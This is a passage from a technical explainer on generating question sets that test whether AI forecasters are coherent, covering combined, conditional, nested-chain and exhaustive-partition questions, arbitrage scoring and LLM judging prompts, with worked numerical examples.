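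The last sentence of the disjunction is easy to get wrong. In the Moon seed, unclear information makes the whole question resolve No, so in the disjunction this rule must apply only to (b). A generator might instead move it to the end and apply it to the whole disjunction, which would then resolve No if people had walked on Mars but reports about the Moon were unclear, even though P would have resolved Yes.

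Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities of 0.30 to P, 0.20 to Q, 0.15 to their conjunction and 0.50 to their disjunction. These are much too high for the actual events, but they make the arithmetic easier to see. The conjunction is no more likely than either event, and the disjunction is no more likely than the two added together, so the forecasts pass both the AND and OR checks. But P and Q add to 0.50, while the conjunction and disjunction add to 0.65, and these sums should be equal.

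A contract pays a dollar if the answer to its question is Yes. At fixed prices, a trader could buy one contract on P and one on Q for a total of 50 cents, and sell one on "P and Q" and one on "P or Q" for a total of 65 cents. The trader then collects and pays out the same amount, which is two dollars if both events happen, one dollar if exactly one does, and nothing if neither does. The trader therefore keeps 15 cents whatever happens. With prices that move as the trader bets, the arbitrage score is about 0.015, above the cut-off of 0.01.

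If the forecaster had given the conjunction a probability of 0.10 instead, the gap would have been 0.10 and the score about 0.007, which passes. The same gap in a negation pair, with forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, just fails. A gap spread over four forecasts requires a smaller error in each than the same gap spread over two, so its score is lower.

### One natural question or two listed ones?

The combined questions above read roughly like something a person might ask. A pipeline can instead copy both original questions in full and add a rule for combining their answers, such as "Answer Yes if at least one of these questions resolves Yes."

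Paleka and colleagues decided against this. They thought that a separate, unnatural format might make language models behave differently on combined questions than on ordinary ones, so the check would partly measure the reaction to the format. They also thought natural questions would be easier to use in future work, where an advanced model might judge whether a group of forecasts makes sense together without relying on a simple logical formula.

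Listing the original questions is exact because the combined answer depends on their answers by definition. The generator can't drop a source, loosen a threshold or move a clause, so a judge has almost nothing left to check. However, many question bodies begin with "This question will resolve as Yes if", and in a list it may not be obvious which question "this" refers to. Labeling them Question A and Question B solves that.

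The worry about format is reasonable, but researchers could test it by asking the same forecaster about the same pairs in both forms. The results could differ in either direction, because a strange format might confuse a model, while two separately labeled questions might lead it to estimate each probability and then combine them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* reports that eliciting forecasts together may make them more coherent, which suggests that this second effect could matter. The argument about future graders is weaker for anyone who only wants to run the six checks in the table.

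For these checks, exact wording seems more important than natural wording, because an error produces spurious violations, while an unusual format at least affects every combined question in the same way. A pipeline can also mix the two designs by having the generator write a natural title and a program paste in both bodies under (a) and (b). Then only the title can misstate the events, and an instruction that the body takes precedence makes such an error less harmful. Paraphrases can't be made by copying, because the text has to be reworded.

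### Composition by program

Researchers had combined events mechanically for human forecasters long before language models could write questions. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues build complex events from basic ones using "and", "or" and "not". For example, one basic event is Google's stock outperforming the NASDAQ index in the third quarter, and a complex event is Google outperforming the index and the American economy growing in the same quarter. They argue that analysts should ask about such combinations because experts know something about how events are connected, and forecasts of single events leave that knowledge out.

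People are often incoherent on these questions too. In an illustration by Predd and colleagues, a judge named Chris assigns a probability of 0.95 to one event, 0.00 to another and 0.60 to their conjunction. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, which means rating a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts. Predd and colleagues build on a proposal by Osherson and Vardi to replace such forecasts with the closest coherent ones, measured by the sum of squared changes. For Chris, this leaves the first forecast at 0.95 and moves the other two to 0.30.

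The calculation becomes very hard for large collections because n basic events have 2ⁿ possible combinations of answers, which is more than a million for 20 events. Predd and colleagues note that researchers often limit each complex event to three basic ones, and use this limit to divide a collection into small groups and repair each group in turn, repeatedly. This is much faster but doesn't guarantee that the whole collection ends up coherent.

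Tests that score each question set separately have the same limitation. Suppose a forecaster gives three events a probability of 0.5 each and says that no two of them can both happen. Every pair passes the AND check, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. But the probabilities of three mutually exclusive events can add to at most 1, and these add to 1.5. Someone would have to look at all three events together to notice the inconsistency.

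*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests language models in rounds of 1,000 questions. Half are ordinary questions, and half are "combination questions", which a program builds by pairing two ordinary questions from the same source. For each pair, the forecaster had to give probabilities for all four outcomes: both Yes, only the first Yes, only the second Yes, and both No. No model had to write a new question body, and the answers to the two original questions determined the answer to each combination.

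The question bank held 6,435 ordinary questions when Karger and colleagues described it, which gave more than six million pairs. The benchmark asked for forecasts of all four combinations of each pair, so a pair from prediction markets needed 4 forecasts. A pair from datasets needed 32, because each combination was asked at eight dates from a week to ten years ahead. Conference slides from ForecastBench (2025) show that each half of a round had 250 market and 250 dataset questions. One round therefore required 11,250 forecasts, of which 9,000 were for combinations. Karger and colleagues left combinations out of the human surveys because expert forecasters are expensive.

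They wanted to measure whether forecasters understand how events are related, so they accepted unrelated pairs too. One example is the S&P 500 stock index reaching a record high, which probably has nothing to do with Spain winning the World Cup but a lot to do with whether there is a recession. The same forecasts could also serve as a coherence test, which would be stricter than ANDOR because it has three equations instead of one. The four probabilities must add to 1, the two in which P happens must add to the forecast for P, and the two in which Q happens must add to the forecast for Q. All the necessary forecasts were available because both original questions were in the same round.

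ForecastBench appears to have stopped issuing these questions. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, announced a new version with 500 questions per round, 250 from markets and 250 from datasets. This matches the half of each old round that consisted of ordinary questions. The announcement does not mention combinations, and *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, the instructions for entrants by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, gives the same total. Descriptions of the benchmark by the research organization Epoch AI and in Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also list only market and dataset questions.

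## How are conditional questions generated, and where do they go wrong?

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. Fluri and colleagues used such questions in 2023 for their Bayes' rule check, and three of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues built in 2024 depend on them. In one of their published examples, the question is whether the global space industry will generate annual revenues above $1 trillion by the end of 2027, given that Democrats win control of the US House of Representatives in the 2026 midterms. (The election has since taken place, so the condition is no longer open.)

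### What the question has to state

If the Democrats don't win the House, nobody can observe what space revenues would have been if they had. The question is then void, counting as neither Yes nor No. Paleka and colleagues record the answer as "None", and in their scoring a bet on it neither gains nor loses. A prediction market has to refund such bets, which the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives as one reason markets have been slow to offer conditional questions.

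A complete conditional question therefore needs two sets of resolution criteria and a rule for the void case. Paleka and colleagues give only the titles in their example, so the body below is an illustration.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Condition | The Democratic Party wins at least 218 of the 435 House seats in the elections of November 3, 2026, according to the certified results. |
| Outcome | The global space industry has revenues above $1 trillion in 2027 or any earlier calendar year, according to the Space Foundation's annual estimates published by December 31, 2028. |
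| Void rule | If the condition is not met, this question is void and resolves neither Yes nor No. |
| Forecast wanted | The probability of the outcome, assuming that the condition is met. |

The void rule matters because the right forecast depends on how the question resolves when the condition fails. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats a 70% chance of winning the House, and gives the revenue target a 20% chance of being met if they win. The right forecast is 20% only if the question is void when the Democrats don't win. If the body instead ends with the usual "otherwise, this question resolves No", the question resolves Yes only when both events happen, so the right forecast is 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. A generator can easily make this mistake by copying the whole body of the outcome question, including its last sentence. If the question resolves Yes whenever the condition fails, the right forecast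 is 44%, which is the 14% plus the 30% chance that the Democrats don't win.

The instructions to the forecaster can cause the same confusion. Paleka and colleagues asked for the probability of each question "resolving YES". Taken literally, the answer for this conditional question is 14%, because there is a 30% chance that it will be void. Their data format labels conditional questions as a separate type, but the forecaster doesn't receive the label, so the title or body has to explain when the question is void.

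### The three conditional checks

Q is the condition, P is the outcome, and P∣Q means "P given Q". As before, a is the probability that both events happen, b that only P happens, c that only Q happens, and d that neither does. Q happens with probability a + c. The conditional probability of P given Q is the share of those cases in which P also happens, a/(a + c).

| Check | Questions | Condition | Reason |
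|---|---|---|---|
| COND | Q, P∣Q, P∧Q | F(Q) × F(P∣Q) = F(P∧Q) | (a + c) × a/(a + c) = a |
| CONDCOND | Q, P∣Q, R∣(P∧Q), P∧Q∧R | F(Q) × F(P∣Q) × F(R∣P∧Q) = F(P∧Q∧R) | The COND rule, applied twice |
| EXPEVIDENCE | Q, P∣Q, P∣¬Q, P | F(Q) × F(P∣Q) + (1 − F(Q)) × F(P∣¬Q) = F(P) | P happens either with Q (a) or without it (b) |

Paleka and colleagues use P as the condition in the first two checks. The letters are swapped here so that Q is the first condition in every check.

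The space example is an EXPEVIDENCE set, made up of the plain revenue question, the plain House question, and two conditional versions of the revenue question. One is conditional on a Democratic majority and the other is "conditional on the Democratic Party failing to gain a majority". With the numbers above, a coherent forecaster must give the plain revenue question a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 17%. A forecast of 25% would be incoherent whatever the chance of a Democratic win, because the plain forecast has to lie between the two conditional ones, 10% and 20%.

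A COND set about the same events would contain the House question, the revenue question given a Democratic majority, and a question about both events, with forecasts of 70%, 20% and 14%. CONDCOND needs a third seed question, such as whether Congress will increase NASA's budget for 2029. If the increase has a 50% chance given the other two events, the probability of all three must be 7%. The generator has to fit two sets of criteria into one condition and three into the final conjunction, which gives it more chances to omit a detail.

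COND and EXPEVIDENCE catch different errors. A forecaster that ignores every condition returns F(P) for both conditional questions, so it always passes EXPEVIDENCE, because the average of two equal numbers is that same number. A forecaster that returns 50% for everything also passes EXPEVIDENCE, but it fails COND because its forecast for the conjunction is 0.5 instead of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

### When the forecaster misreads "if"

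In elementary logic, "if Q then P" means "either Q fails or P happens", so it is true whenever Q is false. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the everyday example "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50", which people typically read as "if and only if". Neither reading has the same probability as P given Q.

To see how much a misreading matters, we can use the exact score that Paleka and colleagues derive for COND. Let m be the product F(Q) × F(P∣Q) and j the forecast for the conjunction. Then

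V = −2 log( √(m × j) + √((1 − m)(1 − j)) ).

This is the same formula as for paraphrases, with m and j treated as two forecasts of one event. The table applies it to a forecaster that assigns a probability of 0.7 to Q and 0.14 to the conjunction, and answers the conditional question according to different readings.

| Reading of "P given Q" | Answer | Answer × 0.7 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is P in the cases where Q happens? (correct) | 0.20 | 0.140 | 0 |
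| Either Q fails or P happens | 0.44 | 0.308 | 0.042 |
| Both happen or neither does | 0.41 | 0.287 | 0.033 |
| Both happen | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.004 |
| P, ignoring Q | 0.17 | 0.119 | 0.001 |

The second and third readings go well over the cut-off of 0.01. The last two pass, although both are also wrong.

Here is how a trader could profit from the answer of 0.44. The trader pushes the price of Q down from 0.70 to about 0.66 and the conditional price down from 0.44 to about 0.32, and pushes the price of the conjunction up from 0.14 to about 0.21. The profits and losses, in cents, are:

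| What happens | Bet on Q | Bet on P∣Q | Bet on P∧Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q and P | −6.1 | −31.2 | +41.5 | +4.2 |
| Q but not P | −6.1 | +19.1 | −8.8 | +4.2 |
| Not Q | +13.0 | 0 (void) | −8.8 | +4.2 |

A forecaster who reads the conditional question as "either Q fails or P happens" will give an answer that is too high by (1 − F(Q)) × (1 − F(P∣Q)), which here is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The error is small when Q is nearly certain and large when Q is unlikely. If Q had only a 5% chance, this forecaster would give 96% to an outcome whose conditional probability is 20%. This misreading is the forecaster's mistake if the question has a clear void rule, but if it has none, the generator is partly at fault and the violation may be spurious.

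This misreading probably wasn't the main reason for the high failure rates in 2024. On news questions, GPT-4o-mini failed 88% of the COND sets but only 27% of the EXPEVIDENCE sets, and a model that read conditions this way should have done badly on both. In the space example, it would answer the two conditional questions with 0.44 and 0.73, which average to 0.527 when weighted by F(Q), while its answer to the plain question would be 0.17. Wrong forecasts for conjunctions may explain the COND failures. The model failed only 20% of the AND sets, but that check permits a wide range of forecasts. For example, forecasts of 0.6 for P, 0.6 for Q, 0.6 for P given Q and 0.5 for both P and Q pass AND but fail COND.

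### Conditions that spoil the question

A generated conditional can have a correct void rule but a bad condition, such as one that settles after the outcome. Paleka and colleagues' example of a pair to avoid, SpaceX's value in 2030 given Sri Lankan rice production in 2040, has this fault, and its condition is also irrelevant to the outcome. Probability theory allows this order, because a later event can be evidence about an earlier one. But the question can't be resolved until 2040, and "if" usually suggests that the condition comes first and helps to cause the outcome. A forecaster that reads it this way may decide that events in 2040 can't affect a value in 2030 and ignore the condition.

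Relevance scoring may remove some of these pairs, but comparing the two dates is more reliable. It would be useful to add this check to the pipeline that Paleka and colleagues tried for building sets around a single source question, because the source question there can be either the condition or the outcome. Comparing dates doesn't help when both events have the same deadline and either could happen first. In that case, the body should state that the order doesn't matter.

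A condition can also reveal news that the forecaster lacks. Suppose a forecaster with no search tool doesn't know about the 2024 listeria outbreak, and gives a 5% chance that listeria will kill more than 20 Americans that summer. The conditional questions then ask about the same outcome given that Boar's Head does, or does not, expand its recall of contaminated meat. Either condition reveals that there is an outbreak, so the forecaster might sensibly answer 30% and 15%. Because both answers are above 5%, the set fails EXPEVIDENCE whatever probability the forecaster gives to an expanded recall, even though the forecaster has only responded to new information.

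In their prompts for news questions, Paleka and colleagues forbid details that reveal events after the supposed writing date, but also ask for enough context to explain events that a forecaster wouldn't recognize on that date. It may be impossible to follow both instructions when a condition is about a recent event.

A forecaster may also treat the condition as something that someone makes happen, instead of as evidence about the world. In Alexander's example, the Democrats may win in 2026 because the economy is already bad, and the bad economy may then continue into 2027. A Democratic win would therefore be evidence for a bad economy in 2027, even if voting for Democrats did the economy no harm.

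Suppose there is a 50% chance of a bad economy in 2026. The Democrats win with probability 80% if the 2026 economy is bad and 40% if it is good. Whoever wins, the economy in 2027 is bad with probability 80% if the 2026 economy was bad and 20% otherwise. The Democrats then have a 60% chance of winning, and the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is 50% overall but 60% given that they win. A forecaster that imagines someone intervening to make the Democrats win will answer the conditional question with 50% instead of 60%. Neither COND nor EXPEVIDENCE detects this error. The COND score is only about 0.004, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 is close to the correct 0.36 for the conjunction, and EXPEVIDENCE holds exactly.

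EXPEVIDENCE also requires two conditions that together cover every case. Suppose one conditional question assumes that a central bank raises interest rates and the other assumes that it cuts them. The bank might also leave rates unchanged. If the chances of a rise, no change and a cut are 30%, 40% and 30%, and the chances of a housing boom in those cases are 10%, 20% and 60%, then a boom has a 29% chance overall. But the check assigns the whole remaining 70% to the cut and calculates 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 45%, so even a perfectly coherent forecaster's answer differs from the check's result by 16 points.

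The safest remedy is to negate the condition's own text. Metaculus did this when it announced conditional questions for human forecasters. Two questions asked whether Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion, one assuming that Bing's market share "is more than 5%" in March 2024 and the other that it "is not more than 5%". However, Metaculus' *introducing conditional pairs* gives the condition a shorter label, "Bing has 5% Market Share by March, 2024". A share that reached 6% in January and fell to 4% in March would arguably satisfy the label but not the full condition, so a generator that works from the label would produce a different question.

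### Conditionals inside conditionals

A condition has to be an event, which either happens or doesn't. "Q given R" is void if R doesn't happen, so it isn't an event, and there is no agreed way to calculate the probability of P given "Q given R".

Suppose we roll a die, and let R be an even number, Q a number above 3, and P a six. The probability of a six given that, if the number is even, it is above 3 depends on how we read the condition. If it means that the number is even and above 3, only 4 and 6 remain and the answer is 1/2. If it only rules out a 2, five numbers remain and the answer is 1/5. If it rules out a 2 without changing the probability that the number is even, 4 and 6 split that probability of 1/2 equally and the answer is 1/4.

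Paleka and colleagues ran into this problem when they designed a forecaster that corrects its answers by generating related questions, then questions related to those. Repeating this with the conditional checks would have produced nested forms that, they write, "do not have a basis in probability theory", so they used only negations and paraphrases for the repeated version.

Nevertheless, their OR prompt includes instructions for joining questions that already contain a condition, probably because some seeds are conditional and the generator has to write something for them. The prompt recommends asking whether either of two lettered events will occur "given their respective conditions", with each condition written next to its event. This stops the model from dropping a condition or applying it to the wrong event.

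It doesn't specify what happens when a condition fails. Suppose the combined question is "P, or, given A, Q", where P and A are independent and each has a 50% chance, and Q has a 20% chance if A happens, whether or not P does. If the whole question is void when A fails, the right forecast is 60%. If the conditional part counts as false when A fails, it is 55%. If the question is void only when A fails and P doesn't happen, it is about 73%, which is above the OR check's upper limit of 50% + 20% = 70%. That limit applies to ordinary events and needn't hold here. The data format labels conditional questions, so a program could leave them out when choosing seeds to combine.

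### Conditional questions since 2025

Wording can affect how a model treats a condition. In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025) gave four open models 144 conditional statements from an earlier psychology study, each in two forms. One form gave a supposition, such as "Suppose Mark is wearing socks", and asked about the outcome, "His TV will be working". The other gave the full sentence, "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working", and asked how probable or acceptable it was.

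Ratings of the full sentences depended partly on whether the condition seemed relevant. With conditional probability controlled for, Qwen 2.5 72B rated statements about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale when the condition supported the outcome than when it was irrelevant. For Llama 3.1 70B the difference was only 1 point. These are 2024 models, and the study doesn't show whether newer ones behave the same way. Even so, stating the condition as a supposition and asking only about the outcome is an easy precaution.

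In FutureSearch's commercial tool *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the user enters the condition in its own field, and the system returns forecasts both for when it holds and for when it doesn't. Because the user doesn't write the complement separately, it can't be incomplete. For conditions the user controls, such as how much to fund a project, FutureSearch provides a separate function that treats the choice as an intervention.

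The system forecasts P∣Q and P∣¬Q together to keep them coherent. This may help customers, but a coherence test needs separate queries. It also needs more questions, such as one about P itself, because any two probabilities for P∣Q and P∣¬Q are coherent on their own. FutureSearch advises users that nearly identical answers mean the condition has no bearing on the outcome, but they could also mean that the model ignored the condition.

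FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios for OpenAI's IPO* forecasts OpenAI's market value 90 days after it goes public, on the condition that it releases a "step-change" model before the offering. To count as one, a model must rank first on more than half of the major AI benchmarks for four weeks in a row once it is out. This is much better than no definition, but a test question would also need a list of benchmarks and a rule for what happens if OpenAI never goes public. The condition could also settle up to four weeks after the offering, still well before the outcome.

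Recent coherence tests have mostly avoided conditional questions. Yuan and colleagues generate only negations, partitions and series of broader and narrower events, and list the restriction to these three types as a limitation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), which also uses questions from ForecastBench, checks coherence on rewordings, probabilities that should add to 1, and thresholds.

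Some evidence suggests that conditional questions are harder for AI forecasters. In November 2026, Alexander spoke to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench. They said that about a year earlier they had found AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because the systems didn't fully understand the concept. They expected gradual improvement, and thought current systems were still worse at such questions than the best human forecasters. They wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average smart person, but were preparing a benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months.

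The institute is also using Freeciv, a strategy game modeled on *Civilization*, to study conditional and causal forecasts. Researchers can repeatedly load a saved game, change one thing and play on, so they can observe the outcome both with and without the condition. This is impossible for a real election.

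## How can a pipeline build nested chains and exhaustive sets of outcomes?

A candidate who wins by at least 5% of the vote has also won by at least 1%. Paleka and colleagues test implications of this kind with CONSEQUENCE, one of their ten checks. If P implies Q, the condition is

F(P) ≤ F(Q),

because Q happens in every case where P happens, and perhaps in others too.

In an example by Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The chance of a margin between 1% and 5% would then be 40% − 50% = −10%, which is impossible. If these forecasts were fixed prices for contracts that pay $1, a trader could buy the 1% contract for 40 cents and sell the 5% contract for 50 cents. Whenever the trader owes a dollar on the second contract, the first pays a dollar, so the trader keeps at least 10 cents. If the margin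 falls between 1% and 5%, only the first contract pays and the profit is $1.10.

With prices that move as the trader bets, the arbitrage score is about 0.0102, just over the cut-off. When F(P) is the larger forecast, the score follows the same formula as for paraphrases, because the smallest correction is to make the two forecasts equal. Otherwise the score is zero, which makes CONSEQUENCE a fairly easy test. In 2024, o1-mini failed 27% of the sets built from platform questions, compared with 58% for negation.

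The generator has to write an event that follows from the seed without further assumptions. Paleka and colleagues give an example that fails. If at least half of the world's population lives in Asia in 2050, Asia is guaranteed to have at least 3 billion residents only if the world then has at least 6 billion people. Keeping the definition and loosening one number is safer. For example, an epidemic with more than 15 infections per 100,000 people over two weeks also has more than 10.

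The direction of an implication is easy to confuse. In the epidemic example, every epidemic that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one, so the stricter set is a subset of the looser set. The explanation in the prompt that contains this example wrongly describes the looser definition as the subset.

### Chains of thresholds and deadlines

A nested chain is a series of questions in which each event implies the next, such as winning by at least 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.1%. The probabilities must therefore never fall along the chain. Someone guessing at random would put two forecasts in the right order half the time, but four only one time in 24.

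Fluri and colleagues' monotonicity questions used the same idea for predicted quantities. Paleka and colleagues connect those questions to scope insensitivity, the human tendency to give similar estimates for outcomes of very different sizes. A chain reveals this only if the forecasts are also in the wrong order, so a forecaster that gives 40% to every margin of victory passes.

Yuan and colleagues score a chain by adding up every drop between neighboring forecasts and dividing by the number of steps. Forecasts of 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.40 contain one drop of 0.05 in three steps, which gives a score of about 0.017. Their GPT-5.1 forecaster's average score was 0.019.

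Testing only neighboring pairs is enough to check the order of a whole chain if the test has no tolerance. With a tolerance, small violations can each pass but add up to a large one, so a program should also compare distant pairs or score the chain as a whole. Suppose the forecasts should rise but instead fall from 0.50 to 0.46, 0.42, 0.38 and 0.34. Each neighboring pair has an arbitrage score below 0.002 and passes, but the first and last forecasts together score about 0.027 and fail.

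Deadlines form a chain when the event can't be undone. If a vaccine exists by June 2027, it also exists by December 2028, so the later deadline must get at least as high a probability. The order reverses for questions about whether something will last until a given date. A treaty that stays in force without interruption until December has also stayed in force until June, so the later date can't get a higher probability.

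Many questions that differ only in their date don't form a chain. ForecastBench asks each dataset question for eight resolution dates, but most of the templates that Paleka, Goel and colleagues list from it compare values on two particular days. One asks whether the temperature at a French weather station will be higher on the resolution date than on the forecast date. A warm day next week doesn't guarantee a warm day in three months, so the eight probabilities can rise and fall from date to date without contradiction.

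The template for economic data is easier to misread. It asks whether a series will "have increased by" a date compared with its value on the forecast date. The answer depends only on the value on that later date, although the wording sounds like a deadline. An interest rate that rises in March and falls back by June gives a Yes for March and a No for June.

### Why "exhaustive" is the hard part

In a partition, exactly one question must resolve Yes, so the probabilities must add to 1. A negation pair is the smallest partition, and a pipeline can build a larger one from a chain of thresholds. For the election, the three questions are whether the candidate wins by at least 5%, wins by at least 1% but less than 5%, or does neither. The words "at least" and "less than" put a margin of exactly 5% in only one question.

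Asking about the middle range also makes the chain a stricter test. The forecast for a margin between 1% and 5% must equal the difference between the two threshold forecasts. To be coherent, the forecaster that gave 40% at every threshold would have to give this range 0%, which it is unlikely to do when it sees the question on its own.

Errors accumulate in a large partition. If a forecaster overestimates every outcome by 5 percentage points, its probabilities sum to 110% for two outcomes and 130% for six. This may partly explain why Yuan and colleagues found larger errors for partitions than for negations.

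The questions must be mutually exclusive, so that no two can both resolve Yes, and exhaustive, so that at least one does. Exhaustiveness is usually harder to achieve, because we can find an overlap by comparing the questions, but finding a gap requires thinking of an outcome that none of them covers. The table gives examples with invented probabilities.

| Problem | Questions in the set | Troublesome outcome | Total for a coherent forecaster | Repair |
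|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | Team A wins; Team B wins | A draw, 25% | 75% | Add a question about a draw |
| Cancellation | Team A wins; a draw; Team B wins | No match takes place, 2% | 98% | Add a question about no result by the deadline |
| Late entrant | One question for each of three declared candidates | Someone who enters later wins, 10% | 90% | Add "anyone other than" the three, by name |
| Overlapping "other" | A wins; B wins; C wins; someone other than A or B wins | C wins, 12% | 112% | Add C to the names in the last question |

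Prediction markets face the same problems. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) estimate that traders on Polymarket, a large prediction market, made about $40 million in a year from inconsistent prices, either within one group of outcomes or between related groups. Their example of a complete group for a match includes a tie as the third outcome.

The organizers of the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but Polymarket's rules allowed only one outcome to resolve Yes. A market can impose such a rule on a whole group of outcomes, but a forecaster that receives "Will Carlsen win?" as a separate question has no information about the group. If the question includes no rule for a shared title, a coherent forecaster's probabilities for all the players will add up to slightly more than 100%.

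A Polymarket question preserved in a Hugging Face dataset shows one way to handle cancellations. It asked which football team Khalil Mack would join next, with a deadline of August 31, 2026. The answer was "Other" if he joined an unlisted team or no new team by then. This covers both cases, but the word "Other" doesn't suggest that he might join no team. A generator that turns "Other" into "Will Khalil Mack join another team?" would lose that outcome.

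Late entrants are hard to include in a set of outcomes because nobody can name them in advance. Polymarket's documentation page *Negative Risk Markets* describes how some events start with named outcomes, placeholders such as "Person A", and an "Other" option. When a new candidate appears, Polymarket assigns them a placeholder, and "Other" then covers fewer people. Polymarket advises against trading "Other" directly because its meaning changes.

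A question set for testing coherence should avoid a shifting definition like this. The last question can instead be "Will anyone other than A, B or C win?", with the names written out. The forecaster sees each question separately, so "none of the above" would have nothing to refer to.

A pipeline can also build an exhaustive set mechanically from any list of events. The first question asks whether A happens. The second asks whether B happens and A doesn't, the third whether C happens and neither A nor B does, and the last whether none of them happens. Exactly one must resolve Yes, even if the events overlap. However, the later questions become long and unnatural, and the generator has to copy each event's resolution criteria into every question after it.

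### The clusters of Yuan and colleagues

Yuan and colleagues have Claude Opus 4.7 build a cluster of related questions around each ForecastBench question. The model writes the question's negation, then "siblings" that together with the original cover every possible outcome without overlap, and further events that form a nested chain with the original.

The 1,587 test clusters contain an average of 7.23 questions each, including the seed, with a standard deviation of 1.63. Of the 11,472 questions in total, 9,885 are derived. Most of the derived questions must belong to chains, since only about 1,580 are negations and relatively few seeds have a partition. That leaves roughly four or five new questions per chain.

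Yuan and colleagues say they generate siblings for every seed, but they report candidate partitions for only 404 seeds in the test set, about a quarter. They don't explain why, and they don't publish the prompt they used to generate the questions.

One likely cause is the requirement for at least two siblings, since a single sibling would just be the negation. The model therefore has to divide No into two or more separate outcomes. This is easy for "Will candidate A win?", where the rivals are known, but harder for a question about whether a vaccine will exist by a certain date, where No only means that there is no vaccine by then.

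The large number of template questions among the seeds may also have contributed, but templates can't have prevented partitions altogether. Only 243 seeds came from prediction markets, so at least 161 of the 404 partitions must come from dataset questions. A question about whether a share price will rise, for example, has an obvious partition into higher, lower and unchanged. The partition results cover only a selected quarter of the seeds, so they may not hold for the rest.

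### Filling a template instead

A program can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the data series and the wording fixed and changing only the number or the date. The relation between the questions then follows from arithmetic, and no language model has to write anything.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* uses this method for daily stock returns. It divides each return by the standard deviation of the stock's previous 60 daily returns and sorts the result, z, into four bins: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. Each question asks for the probability that z falls in a given bin or combination of bins. Excluding the impossible and certain events leaves 14 questions, which contain 7 negation pairs, 7 partitions with three or four members, and 24 chains of three.

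In one published example, a model gave 40.00% to the bin from −1 to 0 and 38.33% to the bin from 0 to 1, but 81.67% to the two combined, which is more than their sum of 78.33%. A trader who divides a dollar equally among three bets at these probabilities can guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents. All three questions use the same source and definitions, so differences in those can't explain the violation.

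Even here, the bins are exhaustive only if the stock has a return. In versions of the test with horizons of 2, 5 and 10 years, the company may no longer be listed by the end, and no bin covers that outcome, so the model is prompted to assume that the stock is still trading.

Templates suit subjects with regularly published numbers. ForecastBench uses them for armed conflict, the weather, economic statistics and share prices, and for some facts from Wikipedia, such as chess ratings and swimming records. They can also produce uninformative chains. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes two ForecastBench templates for conflict data: whether a country will have more events of some type, such as protests, than its recent average, and whether it will have more than ten times that average. A Yes to the second implies a Yes to the first, but none of the 20 tenfold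 questions in that study's sample resolved Yes. A forecaster that gives every tenfold question a probability near zero will almost never violate the chain. Thresholds of 10%, 25% and 50% above the average would test coherence better.

The main drawback is a lack of variety. When Karger and colleagues described ForecastBench's question bank, 3,220 of its 4,375 dataset questions concerned armed conflict, and all of those used the same two templates. A forecaster can answer many such questions by estimating one statistical distribution and reading every probability from it, which keeps the answers coherent. That method doesn't help with elections, laws or product launches, where the forecaster has to weigh different kinds of evidence. *Dutch Books for Language Models* cautions that its results come from one narrow setting and don't directly show how models behave elsewhere.

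Karger and colleagues point out that many of the most important questions have no data series, such as whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years. A language model can broaden such a question in ways that a numerical template can't, such as moving from use in war to any detonation, including tests. A program can change the deadline, as long as it does so everywhere in the title and body. It can also use deadlines of 2030 and 2035 to make a partition, but the questions must then ask when the *first* use after the forecast date occurs. Otherwise, one use before 2030 and another between 2030 and 2035 would make two questions resolve Yes.

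## How can one check that the intended relation holds?

Paleka and colleagues use GPT-4o to write the derived questions and, in a separate call, to accept or reject the finished sets. They publish the judging prompt for CONSEQUENCE, the check in which P must imply Q.

### What the judge has to decide

In this prompt, the judge must decide whether Q will always be true if P is true. The judge must reject a pair if P and Q are equivalent, if Q follows only with an additional assumption, or if Q merely states the criteria more vaguely. It must also reject the error message that the generator returns when it can't find a consequence. The prompt includes seven worked examples, each with a short explanation and then a verdict.

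| P | Proposed consequence Q | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer can receive emails | It is connected to the internet | Accept | Email needs an internet connection |
| The ground is wet | It is raining | Reject | The ground can be wet without rain |
| It is daytime | The sun has risen and not yet set | Reject | The two are equivalent |
| At least half of the world's population lives in Asia by 2050 | Asia has at least 3 billion residents by 2050 | Reject | This depends on the size of the world's population |
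| A crewed Mars mission or a new Starship launch happens in 2025 | A crewed Mars mission happens in 2025 | Reject | Only the launch might happen |
| An epidemic, meaning over 15 infections per 100,000 people in two weeks | An epidemic, meaning that a disease infects many people in a short time | Reject | Q is only vaguer |
| The same as above | An epidemic, meaning over 10 infections per 100,000 people in two weeks | Accept | Q is looser but still precise |

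The Asia example is the most instructive because the world already has more than 8 billion people, so the proposed consequence is very likely to be true. The judge has to decide whether Q follows from P, regardless of how plausible Q is.

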